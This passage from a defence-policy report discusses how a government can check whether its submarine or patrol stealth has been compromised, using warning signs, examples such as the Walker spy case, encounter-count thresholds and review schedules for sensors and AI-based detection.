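| Rival vessels or drones keep turning up near patrols or convoys | American trailing of Soviet submarines | check every track against known rival movements, and change routes |
| An outsider may have seen the force's procedures | the Walker case | assume the rival has them all, and replace them |
| Tests use older sensors or software than a rival could have | longer microphone arrays that threatened to cancel out American quieting | repeat the tests with the best equipment available |
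| Confidence depends on one measure or one kind of attack | American plans that considered only a surprise attack | add a measure that would fail for a different reason |

A government should decide in advance how many strange encounters are too many, because each one is easy to explain away. Suppose a rival vessel comes near one patrol in 20 by chance. Over 30 patrols, one or two encounters would be normal, but five or more would happen by chance less than 2 per cent of the time.

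Equipment and software need different review schedules. A call for research proposals described by CBRNE Central asked about detection technologies that might matter within five years, in five to ten years, and in ten to 20 years. A full review every five years could look ahead over the same periods. AI changes far too quickly for that schedule, so the team should rerun its tests on stored recordings every few months. A spy case, a new type of sensor or signs of an AI-driven breakout should trigger an immediate review.

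If a test goes badly, the government should avoid a sudden, visible change, because the rival might conclude that it had found something worth pursuing.
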